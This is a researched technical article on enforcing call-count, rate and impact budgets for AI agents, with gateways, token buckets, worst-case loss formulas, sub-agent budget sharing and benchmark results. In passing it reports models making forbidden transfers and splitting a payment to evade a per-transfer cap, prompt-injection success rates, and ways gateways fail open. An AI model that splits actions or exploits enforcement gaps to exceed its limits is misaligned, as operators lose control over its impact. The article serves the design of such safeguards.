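# Budget triplets for AI agents: limits on call count, call rate and impact

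## What the three limits are and how they are enforced

A budget triplet sets three limits on an AI agent: how many calls it may make to tools and outside services, how fast it may make them, and how much effect those calls may have in total. Organisations that run agents want these limits because an agent can repeat a mistake very quickly and nobody has time to review every action before it happens.

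The phrase "budget triplet" has no known author and is used here as a label. The closest scheme in the research literature is probably the one in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which gives agents that help run computer networks separate budgets for tool calls, text, time and the risk of a harmful change. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) use three different limits for agents that test software for weaknesses: a cap on each call, a cap on the session and a cap on the number of turns. They add that none of these limits implies the others. The same is true of limits on call count, call rate and impact.

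### Agents, calls and gateways

An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model only produces text, and a program called the harness runs around it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes the harness as the layer that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the place where code runs. For example, when the model writes a request in the agreed format to pay a supplier $80, the harness passes the request to the payment tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Each such request is a call. The model chooses each call based on the results of earlier ones, so nobody can list a task's calls in advance.

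Model calls, meaning requests to the language model, are separate from tool calls. The gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a paper on attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, allows at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls in one run of a task.

A gateway is software that sits between the agent and its tools. It receives each request, checks how much of its budget the agent has used, and then forwards or refuses the request. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends running such checks on every tool call and outside the agent's own reasoning.

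Noumi and colleagues use a yes-or-no function to explain why the location matters. For every call the model proposes, the function returns 1 if the call is within bounds and 0 if it is not, and the call runs only if the function returns 1. The result does not depend on which model proposed the call or why. The probability that an out-of-bounds call runs is therefore zero, even if the model is confused or under an attacker's complete control, because the model can only propose calls. This is the long-established reference-monitor argument from computer security.

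The same rule is not guaranteed to hold if it is written into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before it starts. "Make no more than 50 calls" makes a 51st call less likely but doesn't prevent it. Noumi and colleagues name three ways such an instruction can fail. The model's output varies by chance from run to run. In a long session, the early text can drop out of what the model can still read. And a web page or document that the agent opens may contain hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* likewise says that training and prompts shape what an agent tends to do, while the environment sets the hard boundary. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of prompt injection, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but 100 adaptive attempts raised the figure to 5–6%.

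How often an agent breaks a written limit when no attacker is present depends heavily on the model. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open models a simulated bank, a transfer tool and a limit of $1,000 per transfer, and told them not to split payments to get round it. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 never advised breaking the rule. With the tool, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B's figures were 0% and 76%. Both models are much less capable than current ones, and the test covered only one kind of task.

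Newer models do much better. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026), agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 obeyed a ban on one tool in all 840 runs. This is good evidence that current models usually obey a plain rule, though a test group of 84 runs with no violations is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to 3.5%. A ban is also easier to follow than a budget, which requires the agent to track a total and plan around it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues wrote the total and remaining budget into the agent's text at every turn. Without further training, small models (4 and 9 billion parameters) still struggled to finish tasks within the budget, but training with a penalty for overspending improved their results substantially.

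It also helps to tell the agent its budget, because an agent that knows it has 30 calls left can save them for the steps that matter. But something other than the agent has to refuse calls that exceed the budget.

Enforcement outside the agent can also fail. Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, a tutorial chapter on agent policies, shows a policy file with the line "max_tool_calls: 3" but warns that the policy software does not enforce it. The developer's own program has to read the number, count the calls and stop at the limit. According to Redpanda's documentation, its commercial gateway for agents lets a request through when it cannot read the budget or the current spending. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* explains that its gateway does not enforce budgets when no database is connected, and that the only sign is a warning at startup. Presumably the designers preferred a missed limit to an outage,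 which is defensible for a monthly bill but much less so for payments or deletions. Copies of a service that share one budget also need a common record of what the agent has spent. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, points out that a signed permission alone cannot provide this record, because each copy may allow the full amount.

### Count and rate

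The call-count limit, N, is the maximum number of calls an agent may make in a task, session or period. The gateway counts each call and refuses further calls once the count reaches N.

The effect of a limit on call count depends on what is counted. Lamb and colleagues trained agents on AppWorld, a benchmark for coding agents, and measured steps and calls separately. These agents act by writing short programs, and a program that loops through 100 requests uses one step and 100 calls. Limiting steps therefore hardly limits calls, and it gives the agent a strong reason to pack more into each step.

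A count limit doesn't restrict how fast an agent makes calls or how much impact each call has. An agent allowed 400 calls can make them over half an hour or in ten seconds, and a calendar look-up counts the same as deleting a customer database. If the operator sets the limit per task, it also resets with each new task. For this reason, AWS's advice on agent costs combines limits over several periods: one per loop cycle for sudden runaways, one per task for the work behind a single request, and one per day for sustained high usage.

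A rate limit is the largest number of calls per unit of time. The usual mechanism is the token bucket, where a "token" is a permit to make one call and has nothing to do with the tokens of text that a language model reads. The bucket has a capacity b and a refill rate r, and works like this:

1. The bucket starts full, with b permits.
2. Each call takes one permit out.
3. If the bucket is empty, the gateway refuses the call or makes it wait.
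4. New permits arrive at rate r, and any that would overfill the bucket are lost.

In Microsoft's example, b = 3 and r = 1 per second. Three requests pass at once, then the limiter refuses the fourth and advises retrying in one second. After that wait, one more request can pass.

The bucket holds at most b permits at the start of any period of length T, and at most rT more arrive during the period. Each call uses one permit, so at most b + rT calls can pass in that time, however the agent spaces them. Here b is the burst that the operator tolerates and rT is the steady flow.

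Rate limits give people time to react. AWS says a common mistake is to treat them only as a way to save money, because a runaway loop can then damage other systems before anyone intervenes. Rate limits don't stop calls from accumulating slowly, though. Ten calls a minute adds up to 14,400 a day. *Agent Contracts* (2026) gives a second-hand account of two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. That averages about $3 a minute, which a rate limit loose enough for ordinary work could easily have allowed. Microsoft recommends using a rate limit together with a total cap, which serves as a safety net.

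### Impact, and why a per-call cap is something else

Impact is a call's effect on the world outside the agent, especially any effect that can't be undone. An impact budget, I, caps the total impact over a period. The gateway adds each call's impact to a running total, such as $80 for an $80 payment and perhaps nothing for a look-up. If a call would push the total past I, the gateway refuses it or sends it to a person.

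A per-call cap, c, limits the size of any single action. It is easy to mistake for an impact budget because both are stated in dollars. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, an agent asked to move $2,000 under a $1,000 limit said it would make two separate transactions, and did. Each transfer was within the cap, so a gateway that checks only the size of each payment would allow both. An impact budget of $1,000 for the session would have stopped the second. In general, n calls under a cap of c can add up to n × c.

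The impact budget limits what OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome that an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. Asking a person to approve every call could reduce this to a single action. Anthropic tried something close to this in its coding agent and found that users approved about 93% of the requests and gave each one less attention as the requests piled up. A budget uses human attention more sparingly. A session from the World's Fair of AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, describes it as a limit that refills, where requests within the limit need no approval and the next one over it is refused.

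### The worst-case loss

With these quantities an operator can work out the most that an agent could lose before someone stops it. Suppose the agent goes wrong at a moment when its bucket is full and its other budgets are untouched, and a person halts it after time T. At most b + rT calls get past the rate limit and at most N get past the count limit, so the number of calls is no larger than the smaller of the two. Each call does at most c of damage. The impact budget separately stops the total at I. Therefore:

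worst-case loss = the smaller of I and c × min(N, b + rT)

An agent that pays refunds might have N = 500 calls, b = 20, r = 10 a minute, c = $200 and I = $5,000. If a person needs 15 minutes to notice and stop it, the bucket allows 20 + 10 × 15 = 170 calls. The count limit doesn't stop any of them, because 170 is under 500. At $200 each, those calls would pay out $34,000 without the impact budget, which caps the total at $5,000.

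The first 20 refunds can go out within seconds and cost $4,000. The rate limit allows five more over the next half minute, which uses up the $5,000 impact budget, and the gateway then refuses every further payment. By the time the person arrives at minute 15, the agent has been unable to pay anyone for over 14 minutes. Without an impact budget, the loss would grow by $2,000 a minute until the count limit stopped it after 48 minutes, at $100,000.

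T is usually longer than operators expect, because it runs until the last harmful call has finished, which can be well after the alarm. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may leave valid credentials in other services, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. An impact budget makes the result much less sensitive to underestimating T, which is probably the strongest practical reason to have one.

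The formula also assumes that the gateway charges for each call before it runs. *Token Budgets* (2026) does this for model calls by first reserving the highest possible cost. If the gateway adds up costs only afterwards, a call that starts just below the limit can bring the total to almost I + c, and 20 simultaneous refunds could bring it to almost $9,000. A monitor outside the request path is weaker still. In a comparison of cost-control products by Microsoft, the only product outside that path is also the only one that cannot stop a run.

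The formula covers one set of counters, so if each agent has its own set, the bound is multiplied by the number of agents. In the example that opens *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), fifty purchasing agents each stay within their own order cap and rate limit but together overdraw a shared limit of $250,000.

### Bursts

A rate limiter can't always distinguish a runaway loop from an urgent legitimate job. Suppose a shop recalls a faulty product and the refund agent has to make 120 payments at once. The bucket lets 20 through immediately. The other 100 need new permits, which arrive at 10 a minute, so the last customer waits 10 minutes.

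The obvious remedy is a bigger bucket. With b = 120 the wait disappears, but the same 120 permits are there for an agent that has gone wrong, and the 15-minute worst case rises to 270 calls and $54,000 where no impact budget applies. Other settings move the cost elsewhere:

| Capacity b | Refill r per minute | Wait for 120 calls | Most calls in 15 minutes | Worst-case loss without an impact budget |
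|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 minutes | 170 | $34,000 |
| 120 | 10 | none | 270 | $54,000 |
| 20 | 50 | 2 minutes | 500 (count limit) | $100,000 |
| 120 | 2 | none | 150 | $30,000 |

The setting in the last row has no wait and a smaller loss than the original setting, but an empty bucket takes an hour to refill, so a second recall that afternoon could have to wait. A large bucket with a slow refill works well for rare bursts of work but poorly for a steady stream of refunds.

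With the impact budget in force, all four rows have the same worst case, $5,000. An operator can then set the bucket to suit the work, because I limits the loss. But the 120 refunds fit into $5,000 only if they average less than about $42. And if the gateway reserves the full $200 for every payment until the bank confirms it, 25 unconfirmed payments exhaust the budget, even if each is for $10. Reserving only the actual amount of each refund helps, since that amount is known before the refund is sent. For a job larger than the budget, OpenAI advises pausing for approval and granting a time-limited increase rather than a permanent one. A gateway could also deduct more from the budget for each repeated request, so that bursts remain possible but use up the budget faster.

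All of this assumes that the gateway can measure the impact of each call. A refund request includes the amount, but a deletion request doesn't show how much would be lost. The loss could be nothing or a company's whole customer history, depending on whether there is a backup. As OpenAI notes, reading a file may change no system, yet nobody can reliably undo a disclosure. A gateway that counts only visible changes would wrongly record such a read as having zero impact. Without a measure of impact, I and c drop out of the formula and only the number of calls remains, so the 170 calls in the example could be calendar look-ups or account deletions.

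## Sixty-three budget overruns: when a limit fails to hold

An agent's spending on model calls is easier to measure than most kinds of impact, because the provider charges a published price for every call. Agents still overspend. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 for *Token Budgets* and wrote a software library to prevent them. In some cases there was no limit, and in others the limit did not hold.

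### The catalogue

Khan chose 21 agent projects on GitHub, a site where software projects publish their code and users report bugs. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's mark of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about runaway cost. Khan searched the projects' reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", found 167 candidates and kept 110. A report qualified if it gave a loss or a figure for excess use, if it described a specific mechanism, or if a project maintainer acknowledged the problem.

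Of the 110 reports, 63 describe overruns that users experienced, 28 are admissions by maintainers that a limit is missing or broken, 14 are requests for a budget feature, and 5 are borderline. A second person independently labelled each report as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request, and agreed well with the first labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). By those labels, 82 of the reports are bugs. Khan identified the 63 overruns separately, and no single column of the published spreadsheet reproduces that group, so the count of 63 is less certain than the kappa suggests.

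Khan also sorted all 110 reports, not only the 63 overruns, into eight kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps repeating a failing step | 27 |
| The software reports cost wrongly or not at all | 22 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data keeps growing | 13 |
| The software has no working total budget | 12 |
| Work handed to sub-agents multiplies the cost | 11 |
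| The software silently drops a setting meant for the model provider | 6 |
| Images or other media inflate the cost | 6 |

These counts are approximate. A second rater's sorting matched Khan's only moderately (kappa 0.44), partly because many reports fit two kinds. For example, if an agent keeps retrying because the software ignored its "maximum retries" setting, that is both a repeated step and a dropped setting.

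A limit on call count would help most with repeated steps and with work that spreads over sub-agents, which together make up 38 of the 110 reports. It would do little about calls that are too large, because each still counts as one call. In one report, a component that monitors the agent sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call. In another, one image turned into a prompt of 254,201 tokens, about 31 times what the model could read.

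The losses recorded in the catalogue are small, far below the $47,000 bill from the eleven-day loop described earlier. A single user reported the largest, about $2,150, which makes up most of the catalogue's total. Another user spent $235 in four days when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got stuck in a loop while shortening its own working text.

When maintainers fixed a bug, they often did so within a day or two. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. But bug reports are unlikely to include such cases, since a user whose limit worked has nothing to report.

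For the same reason, the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan acknowledges selecting projects partly because they had budget problems. The catalogue also omits closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent, and reports in languages other than English. As a check, Khan read 186 bug reports from 20 popular agent projects, chosen without filtering for budget problems. Twelve of the projects had at least one report that seemed to qualify. The problem is therefore probably not limited to the original 21 projects, although only one person judged these reports, often from only the title and first comment.

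### Checking before the call instead of after it

As the refund example showed, a gateway that adds up costs only after each call can overshoot its limit by up to the cost of one call, or of several if they run at once. This overshoot is tolerable when calls cost a few cents each, but less so when one call can contain 2 million tokens.

Designers check late because the price of a model call depends on how much text the model writes. Qing Ye and Jing Tan, who proposed the budget scheme in *Agent Contracts*, note that providers report the total only after the call finishes. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it, an overshoot of 40%.

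The fix is to charge the budget up front for the most the call could cost, then correct the charge afterwards. Suppose an agent has $0.30 left, and the model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million tokens written.

1. **Estimate the maximum.** The request is 20,000 bytes long. A token is at least one byte, so the model reads at most 20,000 tokens, which cost $0.06. The request also caps the answer at 4,000 tokens, which cost at most another $0.06. The maximum is $0.12.
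2. **Reserve it.** The gateway subtracts $0.12 from the budget, leaving $0.18. If the budget held less than $0.12, the gateway would refuse the call before sending anything.
3. **Run the call.** It turns out to use 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and costs $0.03.
4. **Settle.** The gateway returns the unused $0.09, and the agent has $0.27 left.

With this procedure, the settled costs plus the open reservations cannot exceed the original budget B. A reservation goes through only if the remaining budget covers it, and settling only ever replaces a reservation with a smaller amount. The limit holds however many calls run at once, as long as the gateway checks the budget and subtracts the reservation in one uninterrupted step.

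Whether the limit holds also depends on the estimate being a true maximum. For Anthropic's models, Khan doubles the byte count, because in requests with complicated tool descriptions the plain count fell short by a factor of up to 1.88. This makes most reservations far too large. Over 5,190 calls, the average reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost, and the median was 2.5 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brings the ratio down to about 1, but adds roughly one to two seconds to every call.

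Oversized reservations reduce the number of tasks an agent can finish. Khan connected the library to Rig, a framework for building agents, and gave one agent 40 tasks with a cap of $0.05. The agent finished 22 tasks for $0.0404, and the library refused the other 18. The remaining $0.0096 would have paid for about five more tasks at the average price, but reservations in this test were about 5.6 times the actual cost, or roughly a cent each, and less than a cent was left.

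The effect on bursts is larger. With a fresh budget of $0.05 and reservations of about a cent, only four calls can run at once, although the budget would pay for 27. The other calls would wait for a reservation to settle, or fail if the software doesn't queue them. An operator who wants bursts therefore needs either a better estimate or a budget well above the expected cost.

The guarantee also fails if the provider reports less than it charges, because the gateway then returns too much when it settles. Khan simulated this with 1,000 sessions at each level of under-reporting. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions went over the limit, and the average overrun across all sessions was 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. Comparing the records with the real bill after every three calls cut that average to 22.9%. The scenario is plausible,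 since the catalogue includes reports of missing or incorrect usage figures.

Khan excludes reasoning models, which generate long hidden reasoning before they answer, because the cap on the visible answer may not cover the hidden text that providers bill for. This is a large exception today. For these models, Khan recommends the provider's own reasoning limit as the main control, with reservation as a second layer.

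For tool calls, step 1 is easy when the request states an amount, as a refund does, but a deletion states no amount and there is no standard table for looking one up.

### Khan's tests against LiteLLM and Agent Contracts

Khan compared the library with five other set-ups on a catalogue task in which an agent keeps retrying. Each ran 30 times with a limit of $0.02. The library never exceeded the limit, but the other five did every time, including the LiteLLM gateway, which in Khan's set-up added up costs after each call.

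This shows more about how the products work than about how often they fail in practice. The task costs more than the limit allows, so any late check will let one call too many through. The 30 runs are also nearly identical, because Khan used a setting at which the model gives almost the same output each time. Khan points this out and relies more on another 160 runs with varied settings, in which the library had no overruns and wrongly refused no calls.

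Three of the five set-ups limited steps or turns instead of spending: 20 steps in LangGraph, 5 steps in CrewAI and 4 turns in AutoGen. In a related test, controls of this kind let spending reach up to 1,395% of a $0.0054 limit. An operator who uses a count limit to control spending has to guess the price of each call.

The comparison with Agent Contracts took three attempts:

- In the first, both systems refused every call in all 30 runs, so a program that refused everything would have done just as well. The paper's explanation also doesn't add up. It puts the expected cost of a call at $0.003271 and describes this as 6.06 times the limit, but the stated limit was $0.0054, which would have covered the call.
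- In the second, Khan's library completed all 90 runs within budget, while Agent Contracts failed to start in all 90 because a new version had renamed its settings. Khan reported this as a null result.
- In the third, the limit was high enough to admit one call but not two. Khan's library, Agent Contracts and a simple counter written in Python each allowed the first call and refused the second.

Only the third attempt is informative, and it showed no difference. In a separate test with one agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates also stayed within the limit in all 30 runs. Reserving budget before the call is what prevents overruns, and a developer can add that step to almost any system.

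The two papers also disagree on when Agent Contracts checks a budget. Khan says it refuses calls in advance, while Ye and Tan say their monitor counts consumption after each action, which is consistent with the agent that reached 56,000 tokens. They may disagree partly because the library's own wrapper crashed in every run of Khan's first comparison, so Khan's test program enforced the limit itself.

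### Budgets shared with sub-agents

An agent often starts sub-agents, or children, to do parts of a large task. If the children share one budget, they can overdraw it even when each one checks the balance first. Khan reproduced this with three children and a shared limit of 60 units, where each child's call cost 23 units. All three checked the balance before any had recorded a cost, so all three went ahead. They spent 69 units in each of the 30 runs.

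Three ways of preventing this gave quite different amounts of finished work. Khan's estimate for each call was 31 units:

| Arrangement | Limit | Calls that ran | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child checks, then spends | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
| Each child reserves 31 from a locked common budget | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Each child gets a third of the budget | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Each child gets a third of the budget | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

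A limit of 60 units could have covered two calls, but the locked common budget allowed only one, because two reservations of 31 come to 62. Splitting the budget was worse. Each child received 20 units but needed to reserve 31, so no child could make a call and the whole budget went unused. Splitting worked once the limit rose to 100.

Khan's library adds a protection that a Python counter lacks. It is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can stop a program from copying a value or reusing it after handing it over. The library's budgets are such values, so a program that gives the same budget to two children doesn't compile, which would prevent a mistake that is easy to make and hard to notice. However, none of the 21 projects in the catalogue is written in Rust, so most developers would have to rely on locks and careful programming.

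The larger danger is copying the limit itself. If a parent with a limit of 10 calls gives each of its three children a separate limit of 10, the four agents can make 40 calls. If each child does the same with three more children, the 13 agents can make 130 calls. A delegation scheme has to prevent this multiplication, preferably without leaving budget with children that don't need it.

Ye and Tan require the child agents' budgets to add up to no more than the parent's. They suggest holding back 10–15% for unexpected costs and returning whatever a finished child hasn't used to a common pool, so that less goes unused. In 50 trials with a team of three research agents, the combined budgets never exceeded the parent's, but in one trial an agent used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000. The rule limits only what the parent allocates, so a child can still overspend. If the check comes after each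 call, every child can exceed its share by one call.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) is a Python library that controls which tools an agent may use at each stage of a task. When a parent agent splits its budget with a child, the library immediately subtracts the child's share from the parent's budget. The budget covers tokens, tool calls and dollars, and a child can't have an unlimited amount of anything that is limited for its parent. Concordat also shortens the next model response to fit the remaining tokens, so the agent can often take a smaller step instead of none.

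Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. A parent with 10 calls could give a child −5, and the subtraction would leave the parent with 10 − (−5) = 15. The subtraction rule was sound, but it conserves the total only if every share is zero or more, and the program didn't check that. It also kept running after the dollar budget was empty. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults. Sikaroudi's published experiments test whether agents wait for a customer's confirmation, so they provide no evidence on how well the budgets hold.

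*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses signed permissions that expire quickly and allow a fixed number of calls. An agent can pass a permission on to a child, but the child's call budget must be no larger than the parent's. This rule doesn't limit the total across agents. If the parent has 10 calls, three children can have 10 each, so the four agents can make 40 calls in total. The system checks each child against a snapshot of the parent's limits taken at delegation, which doesn't include what the other children have received or used. Limiting the depth of delegation shortens the chain but doesn't restrict how many children each agent has.

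The gap matters most for the smallest budgets. In the example policy for a bank, a permission to send money allows one payment within 30 seconds. If the parent can delegate it to three children, each with a budget of one, one authorised payment could become three or four. An implementation might deduct delegated calls from the parent's budget, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't describe this. Their tests cover attempts to widen a permission or to use it in an unrelated session, and all nine attempts failed. None of the tests they describe divides one budget among several children.

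There is a way to let children share freely without multiplying the total. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, a system that runs long-lived agents, charges each call to the agent that makes it and to every agent above it in the chain. The children's limits can then add up to more than the parent's, because the parent's own budget runs out first. For a parent with 10 calls and three children, the rules compare as follows:

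| Rule | Most calls in total | Can one child make 8 calls while the others are idle? |
|---|---|---|
| Each child's limit is no larger than the parent's | 40 | Yes |
| Each child's share comes out of the parent's limit | 10 | Only if its share is at least 8 |
| Each call also counts against the parent | 10 | Yes |

Charging the whole chain suits bursts best, because any child can use whatever is left. But a busy child can use up the budget before the others get their share. When Khan let four sub-agents draw on one pool of $0.05, they stayed within it, but one made 11 calls and another only 2. An operator can limit this by giving each child a ceiling below the parent's total. All the agents also need a shared record of spending, which Khan's library can provide only within a single program.

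Zhang also addresses a problem that matters more for payments than for text. If the system crashes after sending a payment but before receiving the reply, its own records don't show whether the payment went through. Agent libOS releases the reservation only if it can establish that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the full reserved amount and doesn't repeat the call automatically. Releasing the money after a timeout would let the agent pay the same supplier twice within a budget meant for one payment. Under this rule, a series of harmless timeouts can use up the budget and stop the agent, and a person then has to check what happened.

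### What current products can cap

Most frameworks for building agents offer some control over count and rate. Ye and Tan compared eight, all of which limit the number of passes through the agent's loop and the time a task may take. LangGraph, CrewAI, Amazon Bedrock and smolagents fully support rate limits, while AutoGen, LlamaIndex, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's Agent Development Kit support them partly. All but LangGraph fully support limits on text tokens. According to Ye and Tan, none of the eight has a cost budget or a rule that conserves a budget across sub-agents. Ye and Tan were promoting their own scheme, and their comparison relies largely on documentation from 2025, so some of these gaps may have closed.

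Products that sit between the agent and its services differ mainly in what they count and which agents share a limit. LiteLLM caps iterations and dollars per session. Docker's agents share one budget, which avoids the multiplication problem but lets one agent use up what the others need. Redpanda's gateway offers a spending budget but lets requests through when it can't read the budget. Amazon added rate limits to the gateway of AgentCore, its service for running agents, in August 2026.

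Model providers set their own limits, which an agent can't get around by changing the program that calls the model. Khan recommends using these, such as a monthly spending limit on the whole account, as the outermost limit. They are too coarse to replace a separate budget for each agent, and a limit at one provider doesn't count what the agent spends at another.

The dollar limits in these products mostly count the cost of using a model. A request to refund $5,000 may cost less than a cent to generate, and a limit on model spending would count only that fraction of a cent. To cap the refund itself, the operator needs a gateway that reads the amount in the request and charges it to the budget. Concordat comes closest among the systems described here because it leaves the application to record charges against the dollar budget. The application could record the size of each refund, but the developer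 would have to write the code for this.

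## BizAgentBench: what a cap on calls costs in finished work

An enforced limit also stops some agents that are doing their job. To estimate how much legitimate work a limit would stop, an operator needs to know how many calls that work takes. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured this for office tasks in payments, then calculated how many of the finished tasks a cap would have cut short.

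### The tasks and their reference solutions

The benchmark has 50 tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company. In one, an agent has to pay two suppliers exactly $300 and $400 and keep total bank charges to $75 or less. Only one of the payments can use a service that guarantees the exact amount on arrival. An agent that uses it for the smaller payment incurs $80 in charges and fails the task, even though both suppliers receive the right amount.

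To work this out, the agent has to search 789 documents, some of them out of date, and find the tools it needs among 601. A second language model plays the customer, who answers questions and approves specific payments.

A run succeeds only if the agent achieves what the customer asked for, follows the rules at every step, and leaves protected records alone. A program checks all three conditions against the records of the run. In one case, an account held $60 and had to keep at least $20 throughout. The agent paid out the full $60, and later refunds and adjustments brought the closing balance to $28.66. The run failed because the account had been empty in between. Claude Opus 5 did best, meeting all three conditions on 64.0% of tasks.

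Zhao and colleagues also built a reference solution for each task, which passes every check. These solutions take 111.8 calls on average, with a median of 100.5 and a range from 51 to 282. Each one proves that its task is possible, but a shorter solution may exist.

### The cut-off analysis

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted each task three times with no limit on calls. It succeeded in 65 of the 150 runs and averaged 191.3 calls, 1.71 times the reference figure. Zhao and colleagues then worked out how many runs would still have succeeded if a gateway had stopped each one at a fixed multiple of its task's reference count:

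| Limit on calls | Successful runs out of 150 | Share of the 65 successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | – |
| 2 × reference | 40 | 38% |
| 1.5 × reference | 10 | 85% |
| 1.2 × reference | 1 | 98% |

Even a cap of twice the reference count, about 224 calls for an average task, would have eliminated more than a third of the finished work.

The right multiple depends heavily on the model. GLM-5.3-Flash had the same success rate as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but averaged only 118.3 calls, so a limit that ruins one agent's work might barely affect the other's. More calls also don't reliably mean more progress, since Qwen3.5-397B-A17B averaged 216.4 calls and succeeded once in 150 runs.

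### Most of the extra calls are look-ups

The averages for each kind of call show where DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went beyond the reference solutions:

| Kind of call | Reference solutions | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 59.2 | 111.1 |
| Searching and reading documents | 11.5 | 43.3 |
| Business operations | 28.7 | 26.9 |
| All calls, including other kinds | 111.8 | 191.3 |

Business operations include the calls that move money and some that only inspect results. The agent made slightly fewer business operations than the reference solutions did, so all of its excess calls were lookups. It opened about 20 different documents per task, while the reference solutions needed about five, and some of the extra documents covered similar products with different rules. About 16 database queries per run repeated an earlier query and got the same answer, though some of these repeats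 may have been deliberate checks.

This is a good argument for counting reads and writes separately. A single limit has to be large enough for all the reading, which makes it far too loose for payments. If an operator allows 287 calls per task, an agent that goes wrong can make 287 payments. With separate limits of, say, 250 look-ups and 45 business operations, it could make at most 45 payments, and the average task would still fit comfortably. Zhao and colleagues didn't test separate limits or report how widely the number of operations varies between runs, so 45 is only an illustration.

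A loose limit on reads is safe only where reading is harmless, which excludes confidential files.

A cap on calls might also lead agents to break more rules, if they skip reads to stay under it. GLM-5.3-Flash, which made far fewer calls than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, broke a rule during the task in 29.3% of its runs, compared with 9.3% for DeepSeek. Less checking could be the cause, but we can't tell from only two models that also differ in many other ways.

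### Agents that know their limit

The cut-off analysis has a serious weakness because Zhao and colleagues applied the limits afterwards, to runs in which the agent had not been told of any limit and had no reason to save calls. An agent told it had 168 calls might have stopped reading after the tenth document. The losses in the table are therefore probably too high for agents that can see their budget, but the analysis can't show by how much.

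*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of showing an agent its budget. The agents answered hard questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a separate limit on calls to each tool. In half of the tests, a short text called Budget Tracker showed the agent, after each tool response, how many calls it had used and how many it had left. The text also included advice on how to search with a large or a small budget.

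With limits of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one question set, BrowseComp, are more useful for choosing a limit:

| Limit per tool | Budget Tracker | Correct answers | Average searches | Average pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 |
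| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 |

Cutting the call limit from 100 to 10 lowered the score by 2.3 points, and showing the agent its budget with a tracker recovered the loss. At the same limit, the agent with the tracker made more calls than the agent without it, so the gain came partly from using more of its allowance. The evidence is limited, because these differences are only about twice the spread between repeated runs (1.2 points at the limit of 100) and the models are now old. Still, telling an agent its budget takes almost no effort and seems to help.

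An agent needs enough calls even when it knows its budget. In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026) built an agent that answers questions about a fictional bicycle factory by searching a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) and the database tables attached to it. The agent received its budget at the start and a warning when it had used about 80% of it.

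With a budget of 10 calls, the agent answered 63.6% of 258 questions correctly and ran out of calls on 118 of them. Accuracy rose steeply up to a budget of 30 calls, when the agent reached the limit on only 11 questions, and then levelled off. In the main experiment, which used the same model and allowed up to 45 turns, the agent answered 87.6% correctly and averaged 14.8 calls. The limit therefore reduced accuracy until it was about twice the average number of calls.

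Running out of budget did less harm here than it would in a payments task, because a partial search can still produce the right answer, while an agent that has paid only one of two suppliers has not finished the job. With 10 calls, the agent gave about 164 correct answers, but only 140 questions stayed within the budget. At least 24 correct answers must therefore have come from questions where the agent had to answer before it finished searching.

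Agents can finish some tasks with very few spare calls. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) enforced a limit while the agents worked, set only two calls above the proven minimum for each task. Across 21 combinations of model and settings, agents still succeeded in 82.1% of the main tests. Most of these tasks needed between two and seven calls, and the right tools were always among those available to the agent. An agent that has to find its tools and rules first, as in BizAgentBench, needs many more spare calls. Xu and colleagues did not vary the call limit, so their results can't show how many more or fewer tasks agents would have finished under a different one.

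### Agents are poor judges of what they still need

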